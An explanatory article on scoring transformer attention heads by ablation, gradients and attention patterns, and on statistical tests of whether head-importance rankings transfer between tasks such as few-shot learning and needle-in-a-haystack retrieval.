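# Do attention-head importance rankings transfer between tasks in language models?

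## Attention heads, ablation and importance scores

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Heads move information from earlier words in a text to the word that the model is processing. A large model has thousands of them. To find out which ones matter for a task, researchers give every head an importance score on that task and rank them by score. This importance ranking would be far more useful if it also held for other tasks. For example, the heads a model needs to find a fact in a long document may or may not be the ones it needs to learn from a few examples or to reason step by step.

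### What a head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

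At the current token $i$, an attention head compares that token's vector $x_i$ with the vectors $x_j$ of the tokens up to that point and produces attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. It computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each token $j$, takes the weighted average $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies this by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at token $i$. The model learns the matrices in training. The attention weights determine which tokens the head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it adds to the stream, so a head can attend to the right tokens and still add nothing useful.

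Descriptions of transformers usually stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result $r^h$ by its own slice of the matrix, $W_O^h$, and adding the products, $\sum_h W_O^h r^h$. Each head is therefore one term in a sum, and a researcher can delete that term without changing the other heads in the layer.

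Ablating a head changes what later layers compute, because the residual stream they read no longer includes that head's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) therefore distinguishes two versions of the experiment. A full ablation replaces the head's output with zeros and lets all later computation change in response. The other version first records the intact model's attention patterns and then forces the ablated model to reuse them, so that the ablation cannot change where later heads attend.

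Code meant to ablate one head can delete the wrong term. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention part's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the scores from this faulty method were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (Pearson's r of 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

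GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. Meta's older and larger OPT-66B has 4,608 heads, 72 in each of 64 layers.

### Scoring a head by removing it

Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. The ablation score of head $h$ on task $T$ is the model's performance with the head minus its performance without it:

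$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly solves 78.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. With one particular head switched off, it solves 50.4%, so that head's importance score is 78.5 − 50.4 = 28.1 points. This is a very large effect for about a thousandth of the model's heads. Switching off five random heads together lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Switching off the mathematics head did not change the model's average on four general benchmarks.

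Most heads score close to zero, and some score below it. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed 96 heads of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of those improved it. A score near zero shows that the model performs about as well without that head when all the others are still there, not that the head does nothing.

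Ablating a head can also leave accuracy unchanged because accuracy cannot register the effect. GPT-2 small gets 0.0% on the simple additions in Huang's study, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It gets 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head can greatly lower the probability of the right word without changing which word the model ranks first. Huang therefore scores heads by the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which still varies when accuracy does not.

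Then there is the matter of what to put in the head's place. Zero ablation replaces its output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some reference set of texts. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the difference exact by splitting the output of head $h$ at position $t$ into two parts:

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$$

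Here $\mu$ is the average over many prompts and $\delta$ is the part that depends on the input $x$. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only $\delta$.

Some heads may add the same large vector to the residual stream whatever the text is about. Zeroing such a head can do serious damage even though it carries no information about the input, because the rest of the model was trained with that constant present. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place. Mean ablation of the first-layer heads in a small model raised its error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the paper concluded that their outputs hardly depended on the input. More generally, zeroing one component can put later components into states that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific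 Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a practical result, a cut-down model has to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation.

Mean ablation also has a weakness, since the average has to come from texts that resemble the task. Park and colleagues could not find a good reference set for open-ended mathematics, where prompts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on competition problems, mean-ablating either of two different groups of five heads lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50, so the results barely distinguished the groups. They used zero ablation instead, and interpreted the results only as the effect of turning the heads off completely. The choice of method sometimes makes little difference. When Bair and colleagues' five top mathematics heads were ablated, Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score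 fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. However, that comparison covers only one fixed group of heads, so it is weak evidence about whether the whole ranking would stay the same.

### Estimating the score from gradients

Ranking heads by ablation requires evaluating the model once for every head on every task. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B on 14 tasks. Removing its 4,608 heads one at a time would have taken 64,512 evaluations, or three times as many to cover prompts with zero, one and five examples. They judged this infeasible, so they removed only the 64 feed-forward networks one at a time and estimated the heads' importance with a method that Michel and colleagues had used in 2019.

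The estimate starts by giving each head a switch $\xi_h$, so that the output of the attention part becomes $\sum_h \xi_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$. A switch at 1 leaves the head alone and a switch at 0 ablates it. Nobody actually flips the switches. Michel and colleagues compute how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the measure of the model's error, responds to a small turn of each switch away from 1. By the chain rule, that slope is the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output:

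$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ denotes the average over examples. A single forward and backward pass over the data gives the scores for all heads, so the method suits very large models.

The score estimates the size of the change in loss that zero ablation would cause by extending the slope at the intact model in a straight line to the point where the head is off. Suppose the slope is −0.4 on one example. Turning the switch from 1 to 0 should raise the loss by about 0.4, so the head was helping. If the slope on a second example is +0.4, the head was hurting there by the same amount. The plain average of the two slopes is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 0.4. Michel and colleagues found the absolute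 value crucial because such examples otherwise cancel out.

The gradient score is never negative, so a head that consistently makes the model worse can rank near the top, whereas an ablation score would put it at the bottom. The two scores usually differ in their units, since the gradient score is based on loss and the ablation score on accuracy. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer, which can change the order of heads from different layers.

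The linear estimate becomes less accurate the more the loss curves as a head is scaled down to zero. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) measured this curvature for tokens in written-out reasoning. The experiment gradually shrank one token's residual stream to zero at one layer and compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with the linear prediction. At the median, the fall stayed within about 10% of the prediction. This is encouraging, but the result comes from eight chains of reasoning in one small model, covers only the places where removal had a sizeable effect, and concerns a token's whole residual stream rather than a head. Michel and colleagues tested heads by deleting them in batches, least important first. The model's performance held up better when heads were ordered by the gradient score than when they were ordered by the measured effect of removing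 each head alone, which the score is meant to estimate. This may be because the effects of single removals are a poor guide to the effect of removing many heads together.

Bair and colleagues save computing without using gradients. They switch off random subsets of heads, typically 1 to 5% at a time, and fit a regression that estimates how much each head contributes to the drop in performance. Each search takes 100 to 400 evaluations, compared with the 1,024 needed to test every head in Llama-3.1-8B separately. The method assumes that few heads matter to a given task and that their effects roughly add up, but it is based on measurements taken with heads actually switched off.

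### Scores that read attention and remove nothing

Some of the best-known head rankings are based on where each head attends as the model runs, rather than on ablation or gradients. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, score a head by how often the token it attends to most is in the passage containing the answer and matches the token the model is generating. They ablate heads only afterwards, to check the ranking.

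A score of this kind describes a head's behaviour but is not causal evidence, and a head can score high without the model needing it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is the name "Yuki", where the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes a vector that does nothing to favour "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there but pushes the model strongly towards the name. Ranking by attention places the first head above the second.

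Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was tested on questions that share no wording with the passage that answers them. Disabling the five heads that ranked highest on Wu and colleagues' attention score, computed on this same kind of question, did not hurt performance. Overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.401 to 0.428. Overlap fell to 0.321 when the disabled heads were instead the top five on a score that also counts what each head writes. Attention scores do much better when the model only has to copy text. In Wu and colleagues' copying tests, disabling the 50 top-scoring heads brought every model below 50 on a retrieval test, while disabling random heads had far less effect. An attention ranking can therefore be a fair guide to which heads a task needs, but only ablation can confirm that it is.

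### A few-shot prompt and a needle in a haystack

Two kinds of task make the question of transfer concrete. In few-shot learning, also called in-context learning, the model picks up a task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Bansal and colleagues give a minimal case:

> dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →

The model should continue with "quack". The prompt doesn't state the task, so the model has to infer from two examples that it should name the sound each animal makes.

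Long-context retrieval means finding and using a specific piece of information somewhere in a long input. The standard test is the needle in a haystack, which hides one sentence in a mass of unrelated text and then asks about it:

> [thousands of words on other subjects] In San Francisco, the best thing to do is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. [thousands more words on other subjects] Question: what is the best thing to do in San Francisco?

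Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such trials per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They chose needles that were unrelated to the surrounding text and that the model could not know from training, so a correct answer had to come from the input. With its retrieval heads masked, a model still replied in fluent English, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of giving the answer in the needle.

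Both tasks reward copying from earlier text, which is a decent reason to expect them to rank the heads alike. Induction heads, a well-known type, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues connected these heads with in-context learning, and Wu and colleagues took them as a model for the heads that retrieve the needle. Few-shot prompts often allow copying too. Bansal and colleagues point out that if the examples translate "I like dogs" into German and the query is "I like ducks", the model can reuse the German for "I like".

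But "quack" appears nowhere in the animal prompt. The model has to infer a relation and then draw on what it learned in training, and the heads that carry the inferred task may have little to do with copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scores each head separately for induction and for conveying the task. In the needle test, by contrast, the question states the task, and the difficulty is finding one sentence among tens of thousands of tokens. If this is right, agreement between the two rankings should depend on the few-shot task, with translation closer to the needle test than animal sounds are.

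## Three ways to test whether a ranking transfers

Suppose a researcher has ranked a model's heads on task A and again on task B. "The ranking transfers" could mean that the two rankings put all the heads in a similar order, which rank correlation tests, or only that the same heads come out on top, which top-k overlap tests. It could also mean that the model relies on task A's top heads to perform task B, wherever those heads rank on task B's list, which cross-task ablation tests. The same pair of tasks can pass one test and fail another.

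### Comparing two lists

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient measures agreement over the whole list. If $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s ranks on the two tasks, and no heads tie among the $N$ in the model, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ties are common when the scores are changes in accuracy, since accuracy on a 200-question test can only change in steps of half a percentage point. Each tied head gets the average of the ranks that the tied heads would occupy, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

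Top-k overlap ignores everything below the cut-off. With $T_k(A)$ for the $k$ highest-ranked heads on task A,

$$O_k(A,B) = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Ten heads are enough to make the two measures disagree:

| Ten heads | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on task A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank on task B after a swap near the top | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
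| Rank on task B after a reversal below the top | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In the swap, four heads move two places each, so the squared differences add up to 16 and $\rho$ = 1 − 96/990 = 0.90. But the top two heads on task A come third and fourth on task B, so the top-two overlap is zero. In the reversal, the squared differences add up to 168 and $\rho$ is about −0.02, although the top two heads are the same on both tasks.

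The gap can be far wider in a real model, because the important heads are a small fraction of the list. If the top 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads swapped places with the next 20, $\rho$ would still be 0.9999, even though the two top 20s would share no heads. If two tasks agreed exactly on the top 20 and ordered the other 1,004 at random, $\rho$ would average 0.06. Something like this second case is a real risk, since most heads score close to zero and small measurement errors can reorder them.

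*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares two ways of calculating, from GPT-2 small's weights alone, how closely two heads are related. Over all pairs of heads, Spearman's coefficient between the two measures was 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, it fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall comes from the selection, which includes pairs that only one measure rates highly. The paper compares measures, not tasks, but it shows that a coefficient near 0.9 over a whole list guarantees little about agreement at the top.

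Overlap needs a baseline, because two random lists also share some heads. Two random lists of $k$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share $k^2/N$ heads on average, or a fraction $k/N$ of each list. For two random top-2% lists from 1,024 heads, with 20 heads each, that is 0.4 heads. Under the hypergeometric distribution, they would share three or more about six times in a thousand. Two random top-30% lists share 30% of their heads on average. In Bansal and colleagues' study of OPT-66B, that would be about 415 shared heads even if the tasks were unrelated. An overlap of 30% is therefore far above chance for top-2% lists but no better than chance for top-30% lists.

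*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) sets the list length $k$ to the square root of the number of heads, so that two random lists share about one head on average. It scores each head by how much the vector it writes differs between two kinds of prompt. It also compares overlaps with those of random lists drawn from the same layers, which is stricter when important heads cluster in a few layers. For example, if both tasks draw their top 20 heads from the same eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.4 heads to 1.6. An overlap of that size would show only that the tasks share important layers, which is a weaker finding than sharing important heads.

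The cut-off can change how similar two rankings look, even when their overlap is well above chance. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared attention-based scores for finding the heads that a vision-language model uses to attend to images. Two published scores shared only 2 of their top 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, while closely matching versions of the two shared 38 of their top 100.

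### Overlap and function

Even a well-measured overlap may be a poor guide to whether one task's components can perform another task. The best-known evidence is an early result in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which studied circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small set of components (here attention heads and feed-forward networks) and the connections between them that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

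To test a circuit, they paired each prompt with an altered one. "Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania", while the altered prompt names another capital. The model reads the original prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carries activations recorded on the altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score on the task, $m_\varnothing$ its score when everything comes from the altered prompt, and $m_C$ its score when only the circuit works from the original. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. Running one task's circuit on another task gives cross-task faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues divided by the score of the target task's own circuit.

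Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for several tasks, including naming a capital's country and naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems". These two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the components in at least one circuit were in both. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task, so a single overlap figure cannot predict both scores. They attributed the difference to size, since the category circuit was much larger and so more likely to contain the components another task needed. Two tasks about number ranges had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each task's circuit worked well on the other task.

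Overlap is still useful, since node overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all the pairs. Circuits could do each other's tasks when they were nearly identical and could not when they had almost nothing in common. The prediction failed at moderate overlaps, where researchers most need it.

The same paper includes a case where a correlation over the whole list is misleading. It compares two gradient-based estimates of how much each connection matters with the effects measured by swapping activations. Over all connections, the older estimate had a higher Kendall rank correlation with the measured effects. But the newer one agreed better on roughly the top 50, and it generally produced circuits that were at least as faithful. Most connections hardly matter, so ranking them correctly doesn't help much.

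Later work found the same disagreement in larger models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied ten main tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks tested language form, meaning grammar and word forms or meanings, and the other half tested skills such as reasoning and factual knowledge. The overlap between circuits' connections barely separated the two groups, with a median of 0.15 between language-form tasks and 0.11 both between the other tasks and across the groups. Cross-task faithfulness separated them more clearly, with medians of 0.11 and 0.14 within the groups but 0.01 and 0.05 across them. These faithfulness values are all low, so a circuit found for one task mostly could not perform another. Still, the language-form tasks formed a cluster when tasks were grouped by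 faithfulness, but not when they were grouped by overlap.

That paper's explanation is that overlap counts every shared connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends on how much the shared connections matter. Faithfulness can also mislead, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the task. The results are also limited as evidence about heads, because every circuit in the study included all the model's feed-forward networks, and most connections common to all the circuits ran between those networks.

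Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a broad separation between arithmetic and grammar on both measures, in five models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for spelling out a sum in words could also do arithmetic reasonably well, although the two circuits had no remarkable overlap. A few shared connections may account for much of a circuit's performance, so low overlap is weak evidence that two tasks are independent. Some of the apparent transfer may also come from fixing the circuits' size at 2.5% of all connections, which may be more than spelling needs. In Qwen3-8B, when the researchers kept only as many connections as each task required, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks. A fixed top-k list of heads can likewise include heads that the task doesn't need.

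### Removing one task's heads and testing another

Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is enough for a task. Cross-task ablation tests whether a task needs them. The researcher removes the top $k$ heads for task A and measures the loss on task B:

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathrm{Acc}_B(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_B(M \setminus T_k(A))$$

This number is hard to interpret on its own, because removing any $k$ heads may do some harm. The basic control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The layers need to match because heads at different depths feed different amounts of later computation, and the top-k heads are often concentrated in a few layers. For example, four of the five heads that Huang selected on the copying task in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers. If the removed set also includes feed-forward networks, the control has to match those too. *How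 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that feed-forward networks make up about 4% of Llama-3.2-3B's components but up to 41% of a circuit.

One random set of heads is not enough for a comparison. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to look at one part of an image and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets, matched by layer, scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, while the twelve sets chosen by attention scores scored between −0.30 and 0.17, so a single random set could have made the chosen sets look either better or worse than random. When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped the heads from attending to the image, which is closer to ablation, the random sets did almost no damage on average. The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 sets, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

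The examples used to measure damage should be different from those used to pick the heads, or the selected heads will look more important than they are. Huang did this with 1,000 random draws. Removing the five copying heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, against 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. However, removing the same five heads also lowered it by about 0.27 on arithmetic. The difference between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Arithmetic is a poor comparison because GPT-2 small cannot do it. Still, heads can easily matter more than random heads on a task without being specific to that task.

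The damage to task B also needs comparing with the damage from removing B's own top heads. A loss of 10 points is nearly complete transfer if B's own heads cost it 12, and very little if they cost it 60. If even B's own heads cost almost nothing, the test can't show much about transfer at that $k$. With $R$ for the random control, a convenient summary is

$$\frac{D_{A \to B} - D_{R \to B}}{D_{B \to B} - D_{R \to B}}$$

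This value is 0 when A's heads matter no more to B than random heads do, and 1 when they matter as much as B's own heads. Kisako and colleagues similarly divide by the target task's own score, and they warn that a small denominator can inflate the result.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, used all three kinds of test on models that process text, images, video and sound. They hid a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken or shown on screen, and ranked heads for each version by attention from the question to the number. In eight models, the two rankings had a Spearman coefficient of 0.88 to 0.92 and shared 69% to 83% of their top 5% of heads. Fewer than three shared heads would be expected by chance. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top 5% of heads cut accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while removing layer-matched random heads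 left it at 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues then removed 14 heads that ranked in the top 20 for both versions. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the score fell by 22.3 points more than when they removed random heads, from a baseline of 72.5%. That is a substantial drop on a very different task, but they did not rank heads on MathVista itself, so it is unclear whether removing the 14 most important heads for MathVista would have lowered the score much more.

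### Transfer in one direction

Cross-task ablation can give different results depending on which task's top heads are removed, whereas Spearman's coefficient and top-k overlap are the same in both directions. Suppose task A needs only heads 1 to 4, while task B needs heads 1 to 8 and depends most on 5 to 8. Removing A's top four heads damages B, but removing B's top four does not affect A. The top-four overlap is zero, even though B needs all of A's top four heads.

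In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of eight functions a reasoning step called for from the heads' outputs, and ranked heads by their gradient-based contribution to the classifier. They then scaled the selected heads' outputs almost to zero and counted how many answers stayed close to the original.

In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the heads for retrieving information from the context left 33% of knowledge-recall answers intact, compared with 38% for suppressing the recall heads and 84% for random heads. Suppressing the recall heads left 75% of retrieval answers intact, compared with 8% for the retrieval heads and 85% for random heads. By the ratio above, transfer is about 1.1 from retrieval to recall and 0.1 from recall to retrieval. One possible reason is that a model answering from memory still has to pick the relevant words out of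 the question.

The evidence for a general pattern is limited, though. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the retrieval heads harmed recall no more than disabling random heads. On COMET, a graded measure of how similar two texts are, the ratio from retrieval to recall was about 0.5 in Llama and 0.4 in Qwen, so the full transfer in Llama depends partly on how Ma and colleagues decided whether an answer was intact. The number of selected heads also varied by function, from 59 for calculation to 139 for inference in Llama. Disabling more heads can do more damage regardless of which heads they are, so a fair comparison of the two directions needs the same number of heads, $k$, in each.

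### Which measure to use

Spearman's coefficient is the right measure of whether one task's ranking of all the heads in a model can stand in for another's. This matters for pruning, which requires decisions about heads in the middle of the ranking as well as at the top. Top-k overlap is better for testing whether two tasks pick out the same few heads, provided that it is reported with the cut-off and the chance level. Cross-task ablation tests whether task B depends on the heads that matter to task A. It should be run in both directions and compared with ablating random heads and B's own important heads.

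## How stable a ranking is on a single task

If a model's heads are ranked twice on the same task, with fresh prompts the second time, the two rankings will differ somewhat. Rankings from two different tasks can't be expected to agree more closely than that. A low correlation between tasks may therefore mean that the model uses different heads for them, or only that one of the rankings is noisy.

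### Correcting for noise

The reliability of a ranking is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same task. In 1904 Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank coefficient, showed how reliability limits the correlation between two different measures:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\mathrm{rel}_A \times \mathrm{rel}_B}$$

This is the attenuation formula. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the spread of each set. Random errors leave the covariance unchanged on average, but they widen both spreads, so the correlation shrinks.

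If the reliability is 0.5 on a few-shot task and 0.6 on a retrieval task, and the two rankings have an observed correlation of 0.40, the estimated true correlation is 0.40/√(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.73. Even if the true rankings were identical, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55.

The formula assumes that the errors on each task are unrelated to the heads' true scores and to the errors on the other task. The reliabilities must also be measured in the same way as the correlation between tasks, with the same number of prompts. Spearman derived the formula for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, so it is only approximate for ranks. It also becomes erratic when the reliabilities are low. If both are 0.1, it multiplies the observed correlation by ten, and the estimated true correlation can exceed 1.

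A head ranking can be very reliable under favorable conditions. Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves and scored every head in GPT-2 small on each half. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 across all 144 heads. If rankings on two tasks were both this reliable, noise would barely lower the measured correlation between them. Huang's conditions were favorable because the prompts were short, synthetic and all in one format, and heads were scored by log-probability rather than accuracy.

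### Small samples and few evaluations

Accuracy on a small test set is far noisier. Bair and colleagues used 100 GSM8K problems to search for mathematics heads. If removing a head turns six right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 2 points, but the standard error of that change is about 3 points. Heads with true effects of a point or two would be ranked in nearly random order.

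To check their regression method on Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues compared it with removing every head one at a time. They counted what share of the top heads from the one-at-a-time search the regression also found, and averaged over three runs:

| Model evaluations used by the regression | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

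These shares are far above chance, which is about 0.005 for the top five. Still, two searches for the same heads, in the same model and task, agreed on only about half of the top five at best. Bair and colleagues attribute this to two heads causing most of the damage, while the other heads on the list have small effects that either method could easily order differently. The figures don't isolate sampling noise, because the two searches also score heads in different ways.

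The top five heads for GSM8K and for Arithmetic, a set of plain sums, share two heads. This overlap of 0.4 is about the same as the overlap between the two searches on GSM8K alone, so it doesn't show that the two tasks mostly use different heads. Removing the Arithmetic heads also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points, nearly as much as the 40.6 points from removing GSM8K's own top five.

### Two methods, two rankings

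Repeating a measurement with new prompts reveals only random error. If the scoring method overrates certain heads, it will overrate them every time, so the ranking can be very consistent but wrong.

Li and Subramani scored the same examples with two methods. Both use gradients to estimate how the answer's log-probability would change if a component's output were swapped for its output on an altered prompt. The first, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over five points between the original and altered prompts. The second, relevance patching, computes the gradient at a single point and changes the rules for passing it back through the network. Across six tasks and five models, the mean Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36.

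That figure is for single examples, and averaging over many examples should remove some of the noise. But the two methods also disagreed substantially on whole tasks. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each task from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a node overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

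So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. This is partly because the circuits include feed-forward networks, which made up more than 90% of the first method's circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. The numbers therefore can't be taken as overlaps between attention heads, but they show how the attenuation formula can fail. A method that favours the same components on every task makes correlated errors, which can raise the agreement between tasks instead of lowering it. A fair comparison requires using one method for both tasks, but a high correlation may then partly reflect the method. The correlation is more convincing if a second method also finds it.

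### What replaces the head

Ablation avoids the approximations of gradient methods, but its scores depend on the value that replaces the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the head was providing about the prompt, and it is the only one of the two that measures what the head contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by putting later layers into a state that never arose in training.

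They illustrate the difference with a classifier that depends on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, so the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

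$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_h(x,a)$ is its prediction when head $h$ always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the head's average output and improve it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no more information about the prompt than a vector of zeros would, and any extra damage from zeroing must come from spoofing.

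They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt that has different names. This method causes little spoofing, but it only works for tasks where such prompts exist.

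| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation score as a share of this score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average output | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on another random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about nine tenths of the zero-ablation score, and the ranking changed along with the scores. This is a serious problem for rankings based on zero ablation, although the evidence comes from one task in one small model, and 12 of the 156 components are feed-forward networks, not attention heads.

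The choice of replacement value seems to matter less for large groups of components. When Li and Subramani removed whole circuits, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 across 180 comparisons. Zero ablation may therefore be adequate for measuring the damage from removing a group, but it is riskier for ranking individual heads.

Optimal ablation and mean ablation share a drawback for comparing tasks, because both normally compute the constant from the task's own prompts. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every English-to-German prompt, and that vector makes the model translate into German, the constant would preserve this effect and the head would score close to zero despite being essential. One remedy is to compute the average over prompts from many tasks, but this causes more spoofing.

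### Self-repair

A model can partly compensate for an ablated component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

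The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer's attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they named the hydra effect. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

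Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the same thing happens with single heads and ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They describe several mechanisms:

- **Backup heads.** On the task with Mary and John, some heads copy the right name only when the heads that usually do so are missing.
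- **Erasure.** Suppose that a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.
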